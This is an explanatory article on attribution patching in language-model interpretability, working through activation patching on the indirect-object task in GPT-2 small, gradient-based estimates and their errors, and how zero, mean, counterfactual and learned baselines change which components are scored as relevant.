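# Attribution patching and the choice of baseline: estimating which parts of a language model cause an output

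## Model components and activation patching

Attribution patching estimates which internal parts of a language model cause a particular output. It approximates activation patching, an older and slower experiment in which a researcher overwrites one internal value, lets the run continue and measures how much the output changes. Activation patching needs a new run for every value tested. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the results at once from a single gradient. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a neural network does by breaking its computation into parts. An attribution score estimates the result of a patching experiment, so interpreting the score requires knowing what that experiment would measure.

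### Heads, MLP layers and the residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and maintains a vector at each token position, called the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test bed, this vector has 768 entries and passes through 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). For each position, a head computes how much weight to give that position and the ones before it, then adds a transformed mixture of their contents to the current position's vector. Only attention heads move information between positions. An MLP processes each position separately, and each of its neurons computes a nonlinear function of the residual stream at that position.

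Heads and MLP layers read from the stream and add their output back to it, as Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, set out for GPT-2 small:

new stream = old stream + sum of the head outputs + MLP output

After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a matrix to get a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing each result by their total. Because each component adds its own term to the stream, a researcher can replace one term and leave the others in place.

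An activation is the set of numbers that a part of the model produces on a given input, and a component is any part whose activation one can replace: a head, an MLP layer, a neuron, the residual stream at one position. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also list sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, which are not part of the original model. An SAE is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild an activation a from a large stock of fixed directions:

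a ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here c is a constant vector, the d's are the directions and the f's are their strengths on the current input. Training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero on any one input. Each unit, with its strength and direction, is called a feature. Researchers hope that people can name features more easily than neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things.

### A test case with two names

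The usual worked example is indirect object identification (IOI), the task that Wang and colleagues studied. After the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the correct next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. If Mary gives the bag instead, the correct next word is "John". The first version is called the clean prompt and the second the corrupted prompt, though both are well formed and their roles could be swapped.

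The analysis also needs a metric M, which is the number to be explained. For this pair, M is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The mean difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Single pairs are noisier. Nanda points out that the model has a fixed bias of about 1 towards John over Mary, a third of the total difference, and that this bias cancels if one also runs the pair with clean and corrupted exchanged.

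The task is small, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study sparse features because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and the results can be compared with an existing account of the mechanism. That account covers 26 heads. Duplicate token heads detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before. S-Inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the final position. There, name mover heads copy whichever name they attend to, and the information from the S-Inhibition heads steers their attention away from "John".

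### One patch, step by step

Write a for a component's activation in the present run and b for the value that replaces it, the baseline. The effect of the patch is

M(with b in place of a) − M(with a)

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies the same expression to models that control robots. In the IOI example, the baseline b comes from the other prompt. Other common choices are zero and an average over a dataset.

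Suppose a researcher wants to test the residual stream at the second name, on entry to layer 5. She runs the clean prompt and saves that vector. She then runs the corrupted prompt and records M, which is negative because the model assigns John the higher probability. Finally, she runs the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites the vector at the second name with the saved one just before layer 5. Layer 5 and all later layers then compute from the altered stream. If M rises from around −3 to around +3, replacing that one vector was enough to switch the answer.

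Nanda repeated this for every layer and position. Some of the resulting map follows from the set-up alone. Positions before the second name show no effect, because the prompts, and therefore the activations, are identical up to that point. Patching the second name before the first layer fully restores the output, because it turns one prompt into the other. Patching the final position after the last layer does the same, because that activation determines the model's answer. The rest of the map is an empirical finding. The effect stays at the second name through the early layers, then moves to the final token around layers 7 and 8 without passing through any position in between. The four S-Inhibition heads are in those two layers.

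Wang and colleagues ran ordinary IOI prompts and replaced the outputs of those four heads with their outputs on versions in which the other person does the giving. The mean logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, an effect of −6.71. Patching 4 of the model's 144 heads was therefore enough to reverse its preferred answer on average, with a margin almost as large as the original.

### Two directions

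Wang and colleagues inserted corrupted values into a clean run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) instead restored the clean values of the S-Inhibition heads in a corrupted run. This recovered 1.04 of the logit difference, on a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run. Inserting corrupted values, or "noising", tests whether a clean activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Restoring clean values, or "denoising", tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Both use the same formula, with a and b swapped.

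For the S-Inhibition heads the two directions agree, but as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, they often don't. Take two heads, A and B, that feed a third component, whose output is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't. In a clean run both heads supply the right signal; in a corrupted run neither does. Now patch A alone:

| Arrangement | Insert A's corrupted value in the clean run | Restore A's clean value in the corrupted run |
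|---|---|---|
| A AND B | output falls from 1 to 0 | output stays at 0 |
| A OR B | output stays at 1 | output rises from 0 to 1 |

Suppose a behaviour depends on two heads, A and B. In an AND arrangement it needs both, so restoring one head has no effect while the other is corrupted. A sweep of restoring patches therefore gives both heads a score of zero, while a sweep of inserting patches finds both. In an OR arrangement either head is enough, so restoring patches find both heads and inserting patches miss both. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a case in which the heads' contributions sum, where both directions find every head. It also notes that most methods for finding circuits (subsets of components that carry out a behaviour) insert corrupted values, and therefore recover OR arrangements only in part or not at all.

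GPT-2 small contains something close to an OR gate. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name mover heads by replacing their outputs with averages, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. This isn't exactly an OR, because the backup heads mostly do something else until the main ones are knocked out. Heimersheim and Nanda are somewhat reassured that backup is usually partial. In one study it made up about 70% of the loss, so knocking out the original head still had a measurable effect. The drop of only 5% in GPT-2 small suggests that one can't count on backup being this incomplete.

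An AND arrangement occurs wherever a step needs two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron in the next layer that responds to the two together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the head's output has no effect because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron's output fully restores the answer because its clean value already reflects everything upstream. Inserting corrupted values into the clean run instead identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings.

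Some recent work routinely patches in both directions. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) does this in three small models and adds two controls. The first replaces an activation with itself, which should change nothing. The second applies a random perturbation of equal size to measure how much any disturbance at that location would change the output.

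### What one patch can establish

A patching result is the effect of one replacement on one metric, under one contrast between prompts. The choice of contrast strongly affects which components show an effect. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from an Italian version locates where the model represents the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it handles the landmark. Both prompts in the IOI pair are in English and call for a name, so components that deal with those facts show little or no effect, even if the model depends on them heavily.

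Even within IOI, the findings depend on which words are changed. When Zhang and Nanda swapped only the second mention of the subject, patching with the logit difference detected one of the three name mover heads. When they changed the two names in the opening clause instead, almost every variant of the method detected all three. A component may therefore score low only because the change to the prompt did not affect what it does.

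Patching also shows where information is, but not how the model uses it. Nanda's map shows that information about the second name reaches the final token around layers 7 and 8. That information might be the fact that the name is a repeat, which is what Wang and colleagues concluded from further experiments. But the map would look the same if the information were the name itself and a later component detected the repeat. The result also does not carry over to other kinds of text, where the same head may do something else.

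### Why the logit difference

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend trying several metrics and trusting the logit difference most where they disagree. The logit difference cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a head that promotes names in general. It is also close to a linear function of the residual stream, apart from the final rescaling, so a component that adds a fixed amount to the stream adds roughly a fixed amount to the metric. By contrast, increasing a logit by 2 may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, uses a logit-scale metric for patching because it varies more smoothly and gives steadier restoration scores.

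Measuring effects by probability can also miss components. GPT-2 small has two heads that make the correct name less likely. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. One of the two heads was missed because its score of −0.022 did not reach the detection threshold of −0.027. Both heads were detected with the logit difference, which has no such limit.

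The logit difference M can overstate how much of the behavior a patch restores. In the IOI pair, a patch that only removes the model's preference between the two names moves M from about −3.5 to 0, which looks like half a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

### The cost of a full sweep

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each component and prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) write in *AtP* that the compute required grows linearly with the number of components and can be prohibitive for the largest models. The IOI prompt is 14 tokens long, so patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at each position takes 2,016 passes, and patching each of its 36,864 MLP neurons takes about 516,000. Skipping the nine positions before the second name, where the runs are identical, avoids roughly two thirds of these passes.

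Researchers can reduce the number of runs further by patching whole layers first and splitting up only those that matter, though a layer may appear to have no effect if its heads counteract each other. They also need many prompts to average out noise. Zhang and Nanda used 500 prompts and needed 72,000 patched runs for one type of corruption, even though they patched each head at all positions together. For the larger GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, Nanda's formula gives 120,000 passes to cover every head and position of a single 100-token prompt.

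## Attribution patching: one gradient in place of many reruns

Attribution patching avoids the reruns by predicting each patch's result from how steeply the metric changes around the unpatched run. Nanda worked on it at Anthropic in February and March 2022 and later wrote it up, calling it an incomplete project. He gives much of the credit to the team there and says Chris Olah suggested looking at gradient-based approximations. Kramár and colleagues point to similar, earlier formulas in papers from 2016 onwards on pruning, the practice of deleting the parts of a network that matter least.

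### From a patch to a slope

The metric M can be plotted as a curve against any one number inside the model, such as a single entry of a head's output, with the prompt and weights fixed and the later layers recomputed. Activation patching moves the number from its present value a to the baseline b and measures M there, which takes a rerun. Attribution patching uses only the slope of the curve at a to predict the change in M. If a is 0.2, b is 0.5 and the slope is 4, the predicted change is (0.5 − 0.2) × 4 = 1.2.

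A real activation has many entries, and its gradient g is the list of slopes, one per entry. The first-order Taylor expansion of M around a is

M(b) = M(a) + (b − a)·g + higher-order terms

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Moving M(a) to the left and dropping the higher-order terms leaves the estimate:

effect of patching b in ≈ (b − a)·g

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the first term that this estimate leaves out as ½(b − a)ᵀH(b − a), where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes change as the activation moves. Halving the size of the patch halves the estimate but quarters this term, so the estimate becomes more accurate as patches get smaller. It is also accurate when M is close to a straight line between a and b, however far apart they are.

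Nanda expects each patch to be a small, local change to the run because the two prompts differ in one detail and the researcher replaces one activation at a time. That is plausible for the output of one head among 144, but much less so for a whole residual stream, where the estimate often fails.

### The procedure

1. Run the model on the prompt that would receive the patch. Store every activation a.
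2. Run the model on the other prompt. Store every activation b.
3. Run a backward pass from M through the first run. Store the gradient g of M with respect to every activation.
4. For each component, subtract a from b, multiply the result by g entry by entry, and sum.

Nanda's version patches clean activations into the run on the corrupted prompt, so a is the corrupted activation and b is the clean one. For the IOI pair, it estimates how much patching each head at each position would change the logit difference.

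Training a network also uses backward passes, but to compute gradients with respect to the weights, which an optimiser uses to adjust them. In attribution patching, the weights stay fixed, and the researcher keeps the gradients with respect to the activations. Step 4 involves no matrix multiplication and takes negligible compute compared with a forward pass.

### Why one backward pass covers every component

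Each exact patch needs its own run. Overwriting a head in layer 5 changes everything that depends on it, and those changed values can't be reused to measure the effect of a patch in layer 3. The gradient avoids these reruns because all its slopes are computed from the same unpatched run.

Because M is also a single number, its slopes can be computed efficiently by working backwards through the model. The backward pass first finds the slope of M with respect to the final residual stream. It then uses the chain rule to convert the slopes for each layer's output into slopes for that layer's input, and repeats this until it reaches the token embeddings. This computes the slope for every activation along the way, so scoring all heads at all positions takes the same single backward pass as scoring one head at one position.

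An early activation can affect M through many later ones, and its gradient includes all of those routes. Suppose an early component outputs e, a later component reads it and outputs l = 2e, and M = e + l. Raising e by 1 raises M by 1 directly and by another 2 through l, so the gradient for e is 3. The gradient for l is 1. Activation patching also includes the indirect routes, because the later layers recompute from the altered stream.

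### Two components that interact

Take two components in the same layer, with outputs a1 and a2, and let

M = a1·a2 + 2·a1

M is 3 at the corrupted values (1, 1) and 10 at the clean values (2, 3). The slope with respect to a1 is a2 + 2, and the slope with respect to a2 is a1, so the gradient at the corrupted point is (3, 1). Restoring the clean values would move a1 by 1 and a2 by 2, so the estimates are 1 × 3 = 3 for a1 and 2 × 1 = 2 for a2.

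Both estimates are exact because M is linear in each variable when the other is held fixed. Restoring a1 alone gives M = 2·1 + 4 = 6, a rise of 3, and restoring a2 alone gives M = 1·3 + 2 = 5, a rise of 2. But restoring both takes M from 3 to 10, a rise of 7, while the two estimates add up to only 5.

The missing 2 comes from the product a1·a2. The slope for a1 is 3 at the corrupted point, where the gradient is computed, but 5 once a2 has risen to 3. Kramár and colleagues describe such cases with a simple model in which the effect of a joint patch is the sum of the single effects plus a constant for every pair, which is 2 in this example. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, even without treating each position separately. Zhang and Wang note that the number of extra gradient computations needed to measure all the pairwise terms grows with the square of the number of components.

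Exact patches done one at a time would also return 3 and 2, so the gradient is not the only cause of this. The notation in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) shows why. Let F(t) be the metric when each component i has moved a fraction tᵢ of the way from its present value to its baseline. The exact effect of component i is F with tᵢ = 1 and every other t at zero, minus F with all of them at zero. The attribution estimate is the slope of F with respect to tᵢ when every t is zero. Both are isolated effects, since neither involves moving two components together. Zhang and colleagues warn that accurate scores of this kind don't imply that a circuit assembled from the top components will be faithful when someone patches them jointly.

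Activation patching does have an advantage here, because a researcher who suspects an interaction can patch both components at once and measure 7, while the linear estimate for the joint patch is still 5. Nanda therefore considers attribution patching badly suited to studying how several key activations combine. If all but one of the interacting components are already known, he suggests actually patching in the known ones and taking the gradient of that altered run. In the example, setting a2 to 3 raises M by 2 and changes the slope for a1 to 5. The estimate for a1 is then 5, which brings the total to the correct 7. This method requires a new gradient every time the set of patched components changes.

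How much the interactions matter depends largely on the prompts. A name mover head in GPT-2 small depends on two facts, which name has appeared twice and where each name stands, and combines them in a product like a1·a2. In the IOI pair, the names in the opening clause keep their positions, so only one fact changes and the head behaves locally like a function of one variable. If the other prompt were arbitrary text, both facts would change and restoring one alone would achieve little, so exact single patches would fail too. Nanda defends attribution patching mainly by arguing that it mostly fails where activation patching also fails. That seems right for interactions, but it doesn't cover curvature within a single patch, where the exact result is sound and only the estimate is off.

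### Which scores can be added

All the heads in a layer add their outputs to the residual stream at the same point, so they share one gradient. Their scores therefore sum to the score of the attention layer as a whole:

(b₁ − a₁)·g + (b₂ − a₂)·g + … = (total of the b's − total of the a's)·g

The same holds for the neurons of an MLP layer and for one head at different positions. Nanda's code uses this by storing the product of (b − a) and g for every entry of every activation before summing. A researcher can then sum the entries by layer, head or position without rerunning the model. Exact patching requires a separate sweep for each of these levels.

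The sum is the estimated effect of patching the whole group, and it may differ from the true effect. In the two-component example, the sum is 5 and the true effect is 7.

Scores from different layers can't simply be added, even when there is no curvature. In the earlier example, l = 2e and M = e + l. If the clean prompt changes e from 0 to 1, it changes l from 0 to 2. The score for e is then 1 × 3 = 3 and the score for l is 2 × 1 = 2, and each is exactly the effect of patching that component alone. But patching both raises M by 3, not 5, because restoring e already brings l to 2. The sum counts the route through l twice. In the same way, adding the scores of heads in layers 7 and 8 double-counts any effect the layer 7 heads have through the layer 8 heads. Even within one layer of GPT-2, the MLP's score can't be added to the heads' scores, because the MLP reads the stream after the heads have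 written to it. Separating the routes requires scores for edges, the direct connections between components.

Additivity also depends on keeping the signs. When Kramár and colleagues average over many prompt pairs, they first take the absolute value of each estimate, so that a component's effects don't cancel out when it raises the metric on one pair and lowers it on another. This makes sense for finding important components, but adding the resulting scores no longer estimates the components' joint effect. For example, if two heads in one layer have scores of +2 and −2, their joint estimate is zero, but their absolute scores add up to 4.

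### The corrupted run or the clean run

The gradient has to come from the run that receives the patch. Nanda approximates denoising, which restores clean values in the corrupted run, by taking the gradient from the corrupted run and multiplying it by the clean activation minus the corrupted one. Kramár and colleagues take the gradient from the clean run and multiply it by the corrupted activation minus the clean one, which approximates noising, where corrupted values are inserted into the clean run.

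The two give different numbers, and the difference goes beyond the sign. In the two-component example the gradient at the clean point (2, 3) is (5, 2), where at the corrupted point it was (3, 1):

| Components patched | Restore clean values: estimate | Restore clean values: exact | Insert corrupted values: estimate | Insert corrupted values: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 3 | 3 | −5 | −5 |
| a2 | 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 |
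| both | 5 | 7 | −9 | −7 |

Each single estimate is correct for its own experiment. a1 has an effect of 3 in a run where a2 is low and 5 in a run where a2 is high. One joint estimate is too small by 2, and the other is too large by 2.

Attribution patching also misses the components that exact patching misses in the same direction. An AND arrangement of two heads can be written as a1·a2, with both values at 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. The gradient is (0, 0) at the corrupted point, so both heads score zero. At the clean point it is (1, 1), and each head scores −1. For an OR arrangement, a1 + a2 − a1·a2, each head scores 1 at the corrupted point and zero at the clean point. A researcher who takes the gradient from the clean run will therefore tend to miss redundant components. More accurate estimates would not help, because exact patches into the clean run miss them too.

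It isn't clear how often the choice changes the conclusions in practice. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) computed both versions for models that take images as well as text, to find the attention heads that drive sparse features for spatial relations such as "on top of". The corrupted run replaced the image embeddings with an average over many samples. The top heads were largely consistent between the two versions. This is mildly reassuring, though it covers one type of feature and only the top of the ranking. Both forward passes are needed anyway, so a second set of scores requires only one more backward pass.

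### How much computation it saves

Nanda calculates how much compute attribution patching saves on GPT-2 XL. An exact sweep of 1,200 heads at 100 positions takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, a 30,000-fold reduction.

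The saving depends on how finely one divides the model, because attribution patching takes almost the same compute however many components there are. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 MLP neurons, and by the same arithmetic the saving for neurons at each position is a factor of more than 7 million. If one patches each head at all positions together, the exact sweep takes only 1,200 passes and the saving falls to a factor of 300. For Zhang and Nanda's 72,000 patched runs over 500 prompts, the saving would have been a factor of about 36. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model, which is far too many for an exact sweep.

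Nanda himself calls the comparison "somewhat unfair", because there are more efficient ways to patch. A researcher could first patch each head at all positions at once, then patch only the important heads one position at a time. If 20 of the 1,200 heads looked important, this would take 1,200 + 20 × 100 = 3,200 passes, and the advantage of the gradient would shrink from 30,000 times to 800 times.

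Kramár and colleagues tested several such strategies on Pythia, a family of open language models, using models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One strategy patches fixed blocks of components together, then goes through the components in the blocks with the largest effects. A hierarchical version nests small blocks inside larger ones. Another strategy patches many random sets of components and compares the average effect of sets that include a given component with that of sets that don't. All of these strategies assume that effects roughly add up, so interactions between components can cause errors here too. In the model with one constant per pair, the random-set estimate for a component has an error equal to the sum of its interactions with all the others, multiplied by the probability of including a component in a set.

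The comparison counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest true effects, including an exact patch to confirm each one. Attribution patching needed the fewest passes, followed by the smarter strategies and then brute force. So Nanda's figure overstates the gain over a sensible search.

### A tool for generating hypotheses

Nanda presents attribution patching as an "exploratory, hypothesis-generating technique" and explicitly not as a way to confirm a result. The simplest use he suggests is to rank all components by their estimates and then run real patches on the highest-ranked ones. In the GPT-2 XL example, checking the top 100 candidates raises the total from 4 passes to 104, still less than a thousandth of the number the full sweep needs.

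Attribution patching estimates are worth checking against exact patches even if the method has done well on other models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* made this comparison in two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, the correlation between estimates and exact patches was 0.946. In π0.5, the largest positive estimate was for changes to direction words in the instruction, but exact patches showed that these changes had a negative effect.

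A single run of exact patching exposes a false positive like this one. False negatives are a more serious problem for a method used this way, as both Nanda and Kramár et al. stress. A component that wrongly scores near zero never reaches the top of the list, so nobody patches it.

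## How the baseline changes a component's relevance

In the IOI examples, the replacement value b came from a matched prompt, but the formula works with any value. A component's relevance is the estimated drop in M when b replaces its present activation a:

relevance = (a − b)·g

This is the patch estimate (b − a)·g with its sign reversed, so a component whose present activation raises M gets a positive score. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) write the score this way in *Matryoshka attribution*, using the activation from a counterfactual prompt as b. The choice of b can change which component ranks first, even when the estimate is exact.

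### Activation times gradient

If b is zero, the score reduces to a·g, the activation multiplied by the gradient. Arora and colleagues trace this product to a 2017 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues and call it input times gradient. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a study of heads that act as backups for other heads, calls the same product attribution patching. The name fits because the score is used to predict the effect of setting a head's output to zero. A score that a paper describes only as "gradient times activation" therefore still has a baseline, which is zero.

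Multiplying out the brackets shows what another baseline changes:

(a − b)·g = a·g − b·g

Each component's score falls by its own b·g. Because g doesn't depend on b, a researcher who has stored a and g can rescore every component against a new baseline with one multiplication per entry and no extra backward pass. The ranking usually changes, since b·g differs between components and can be negative.

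### One model, three rankings

Suppose M depends on three sparse features:

M = 0.4f₁ + f₂ − 0.5f₃

The present run uses the clean IOI prompt, where John is the repeated name and M favours "Mary". Suppose feature 1 responds to any sentence about someone giving something away, feature 2 to John being the repeated name, and feature 3 to Mary being the repeated name. The means come from similar sentences with many different names.

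| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation a | 10 | 3 | 0 | |
| Gradient g | 0.4 | 1 | −0.5 | |
| Counterfactual value | 10 | 0 | 4 | |
| Dataset mean | 9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | |
| Relevance against zero | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Relevance against the counterfactual | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Relevance against the mean | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 3 |

M is linear here, so each score exactly equals the effect of its patch. The three rankings differ because they come from different experiments.

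Feature 1 has the highest relevance against zero but none against the counterfactual, because its activation is 10 on both prompts. The model does use this feature, since M would fall by 4 without it, but the feature can't explain why M is higher on this prompt than on the other. Any feature with the same activation on both prompts likewise has no relevance against the counterfactual.

Feature 3 is off in the present run, so its activation times its gradient is zero whatever the gradient is. On the other prompt its value is 4, and each unit lowers M by 0.5, so its absence here raises M by 2. Only a non-zero baseline can capture this effect. This matters for SAEs because nearly all their features are off on any one prompt. A zero baseline limits the search to features active in the present run, while a counterfactual baseline also includes those active on the other prompt.

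The totals also differ. M is 7 in the present run, 0 with all three features off, 2 at the counterfactual values and 4 at the means, so the scores add up to 7, 5 and 3 respectively. Feature 2 accounts for 43% of the total against the zero baseline, 60% against the counterfactual and 83% against the mean. A statement such as "this feature accounts for 60% of the output" therefore has no definite meaning unless the baseline is specified.

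### Six ways to fill the gap

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), a study of image classifiers, traces the difficulty to the idea of missingness. Many attribution methods come from game theory, where a player is either in a coalition or out of it, and the game's value can be calculated in both cases. A component of a neural network can't be left out in this way. It always outputs some numbers, so a researcher has to decide which numbers count as absence. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey methods that score a model's inputs and conclude that all of them make assumptions of this kind. Their survey mostly leaves out the internal parts of models, but the same choice arises there.

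| Baseline | What the relevance estimates | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The drop in M if the component contributed nothing | No data |
| Mean | The part of M that comes from this prompt's departure from the average | A reference dataset |
| Counterfactual | The part of M that comes from what differs between two prompts | A matched prompt for every prompt |
| Resampled | The average drop in M if the component carried its value from another input | A set of prompts to draw from |
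| Added noise | How strongly M reacts to a disturbance of a given size | A noise level |
| Learned constant | The drop in M with the least harmful constant in the component's place | Prompts and an optimisation run |

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can damage a model's output. It can delete information that later layers need, or it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. With spoofing, later layers may process the prompt as if it were a different one, or receive a mixture of signals that never occurred in training. Li and Janson argue that a component's importance should reflect only the effect of deletion, and by that standard most common baselines overstate it.

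A zero baseline removes all information about the input, but the component may never output zero in practice. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero for its main measurements, though it calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model", and repeats them with means as a check. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge when developers train models to reason, splits a head's output into a reference mean μ and a variation δ that depends on the prompt. Setting the output to zero removes both. The relevance against zero is then μ·g + δ·g, and a head that writes nearly the same large vector on every prompt can rank first because of μ·g alone. The later layers were trained with that vector present, so removing it may disrupt them whether or not the head does anything specific to the task.

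A mean baseline removes only δ. The result depends on which dataset the mean is computed over. A mean over IOI sentences keeps the information that a name comes next, so components that supply it score near zero. A mean over general text mostly loses that information, so the same components score higher. A mean can also be a value that no prompt produces. For example, a feature that is off on nine prompts out of ten and has a value of 10 on the rest has a mean of 1. *Thinking Sparks!* eventually chose a zero baseline because the practical versions of mean replacement often separated the groups of heads only weakly. It takes a large effect as evidence only that the model needs the heads when nothing replaces them.

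Counterfactual baselines give the sharpest contrast, but Li and Janson object that they depend on human ingenuity. The counterfactual prompt usually has to match the original token for token at all but a few positions, which is easy for IOI templates but hard or impossible for many broader behaviours. The replacement value also carries most of the information about the original prompt, because the two prompts share it.

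Spoofing can have a large effect here too. When Wang and colleagues patched the S-Inhibition heads, the model's average preference reversed. Deleting the information about the repeated name would, at most, have left the model undecided, with M near 0, so the rest of the drop comes from inserting the opposite information. Li and Janson avoid pointing the model to the other name by using a counterfactual with random, distinct names.

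Resampling replaces the activation with its value on another prompt drawn at random. In attribution patching, the average score over many draws equals the score against the mean, because the gradient g stays the same across draws and the average of (a − b)·g is (a − average b)·g. Scoring separate draws therefore adds nothing, unless the researcher takes absolute values before averaging. With exact patches, resampling and the mean can give quite different effects, because a drawn activation carries definite information about one other prompt, while a mean blends many. A single draw may also happen to lie close to a, which pushes the relevance towards zero even if the component matters.

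Zhang and Nanda credit patching with Gaussian noise to a 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues, who called it causal tracing. This method adds noise to the token embeddings, and each later component's baseline is its value in the disturbed run. If we instead add the noise ε directly to a component, its baseline is b = a + ε and its relevance is −ε·g. This relevance averages to zero over many draws because ε is as often positive as negative. Such noise has an average effect on the output only through curvature, which a first-order score leaves out. The noise level is also a free choice. Li and Janson count this method as only a partial removal because a + ε still contains a.

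### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose to learn the baseline. For a component A and a set of prompts X, they look for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(model with A fixed at a, intact model) over X

The loss L measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the intact model's. No formula gives a*, so the procedure, called optimal ablation, starts from the component's mean on the task and improves it by gradient descent.

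The constant a* does at most as much damage as any replacement that carries no information about the current prompt, whether that is zero, a mean or a random draw. The average loss of such a replacement is an average over the losses of the constants it might use, and none of those is lower than the loss of a*. Because a constant contains nothing about the prompt, replacing a component's output with a* already deletes all the information it carried about the prompt. Any additional damage from another constant or a random draw must therefore come from spoofing.

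Li and Janson removed each attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small in six ways and measured the effect on the IOI task. The ratios below are for the median component.

| Replacement | Effect of the optimal constant as a share of this replacement's effect | Rank correlation with counterfactual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
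| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing was spoofing in Li and Janson's sense. Their ranking also came closest to the one from counterfactual patches, which they consider the best of the earlier measures where a good counterfactual exists. That agreement is encouraging, but the counterfactual ranking isn't ground truth either. The optimal constant can still spoof, because every value the component could take may convey something to later layers.

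Using a* as the baseline in attribution patching raises several difficulties. L is smallest when the altered and intact models agree, so its slope at the unpatched activation is zero, and using it as M would give every component a relevance of zero. M has to be something else, such as the logit difference, but the proof doesn't establish which constant changes that the least. Finding a* also takes an optimisation run, which uses much of the computation that the single gradient saves. The best constant for one component also changes when others are missing. Li and Janson found it intractable to learn new constants for every candidate circuit, so they used counterfactual replacements for the search methods that would have needed them, including edge attribution patching.

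### The case for zero

Zero is easiest to defend as a baseline for sparse features. Most of them are off on most prompts, so zero is their usual value, and it is often equal to the counterfactual value and close to the mean. It also has a clear meaning, because in the SAE's approximation a ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, setting f₁ to zero removes only the f₁d₁ term.

Setting all the features to zero leaves the constant vector c. If one ignores the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, the relevances of the features against zero add up to

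f₁d₁·g + f₂d₂·g + … = (a − c)·g

which is the relevance of the whole activation against c. A zero baseline for features is therefore a non-zero baseline for the activation they describe, and the constant part drops out. This advantage disappears for a feature that is nearly always on. Feature 1 in the example, with a mean of 9, gets a relevance of 4 against zero but only 0.4 against the mean.

A zero baseline gives no relevance to features whose value is 0. This makes it natural for sparse features, but it also hides some of them. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's reading is 0, a zero baseline gives blood sugar no relevance, although that reading would be fatal. In image models, a black baseline gives no relevance to the black parts of a killer whale. The defence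 of this behaviour is that a method shouldn't highlight missing features. That is reasonable when zero means "missing", but not when the value itself, or a feature's inactivity, is evidence that the model uses, as with feature 3.

The zero point for heads, neurons and residual streams is partly arbitrary. Suppose someone adds 5 to a neuron's output on every prompt and adjusts the next layer's bias, its fixed additive term, to cancel the change. The model's outputs and the gradient g stay the same, but the neuron's relevance against a zero baseline changes by 5g. With a mean or counterfactual baseline, the activation a and the baseline b both rise by 5, so the relevance doesn't change.

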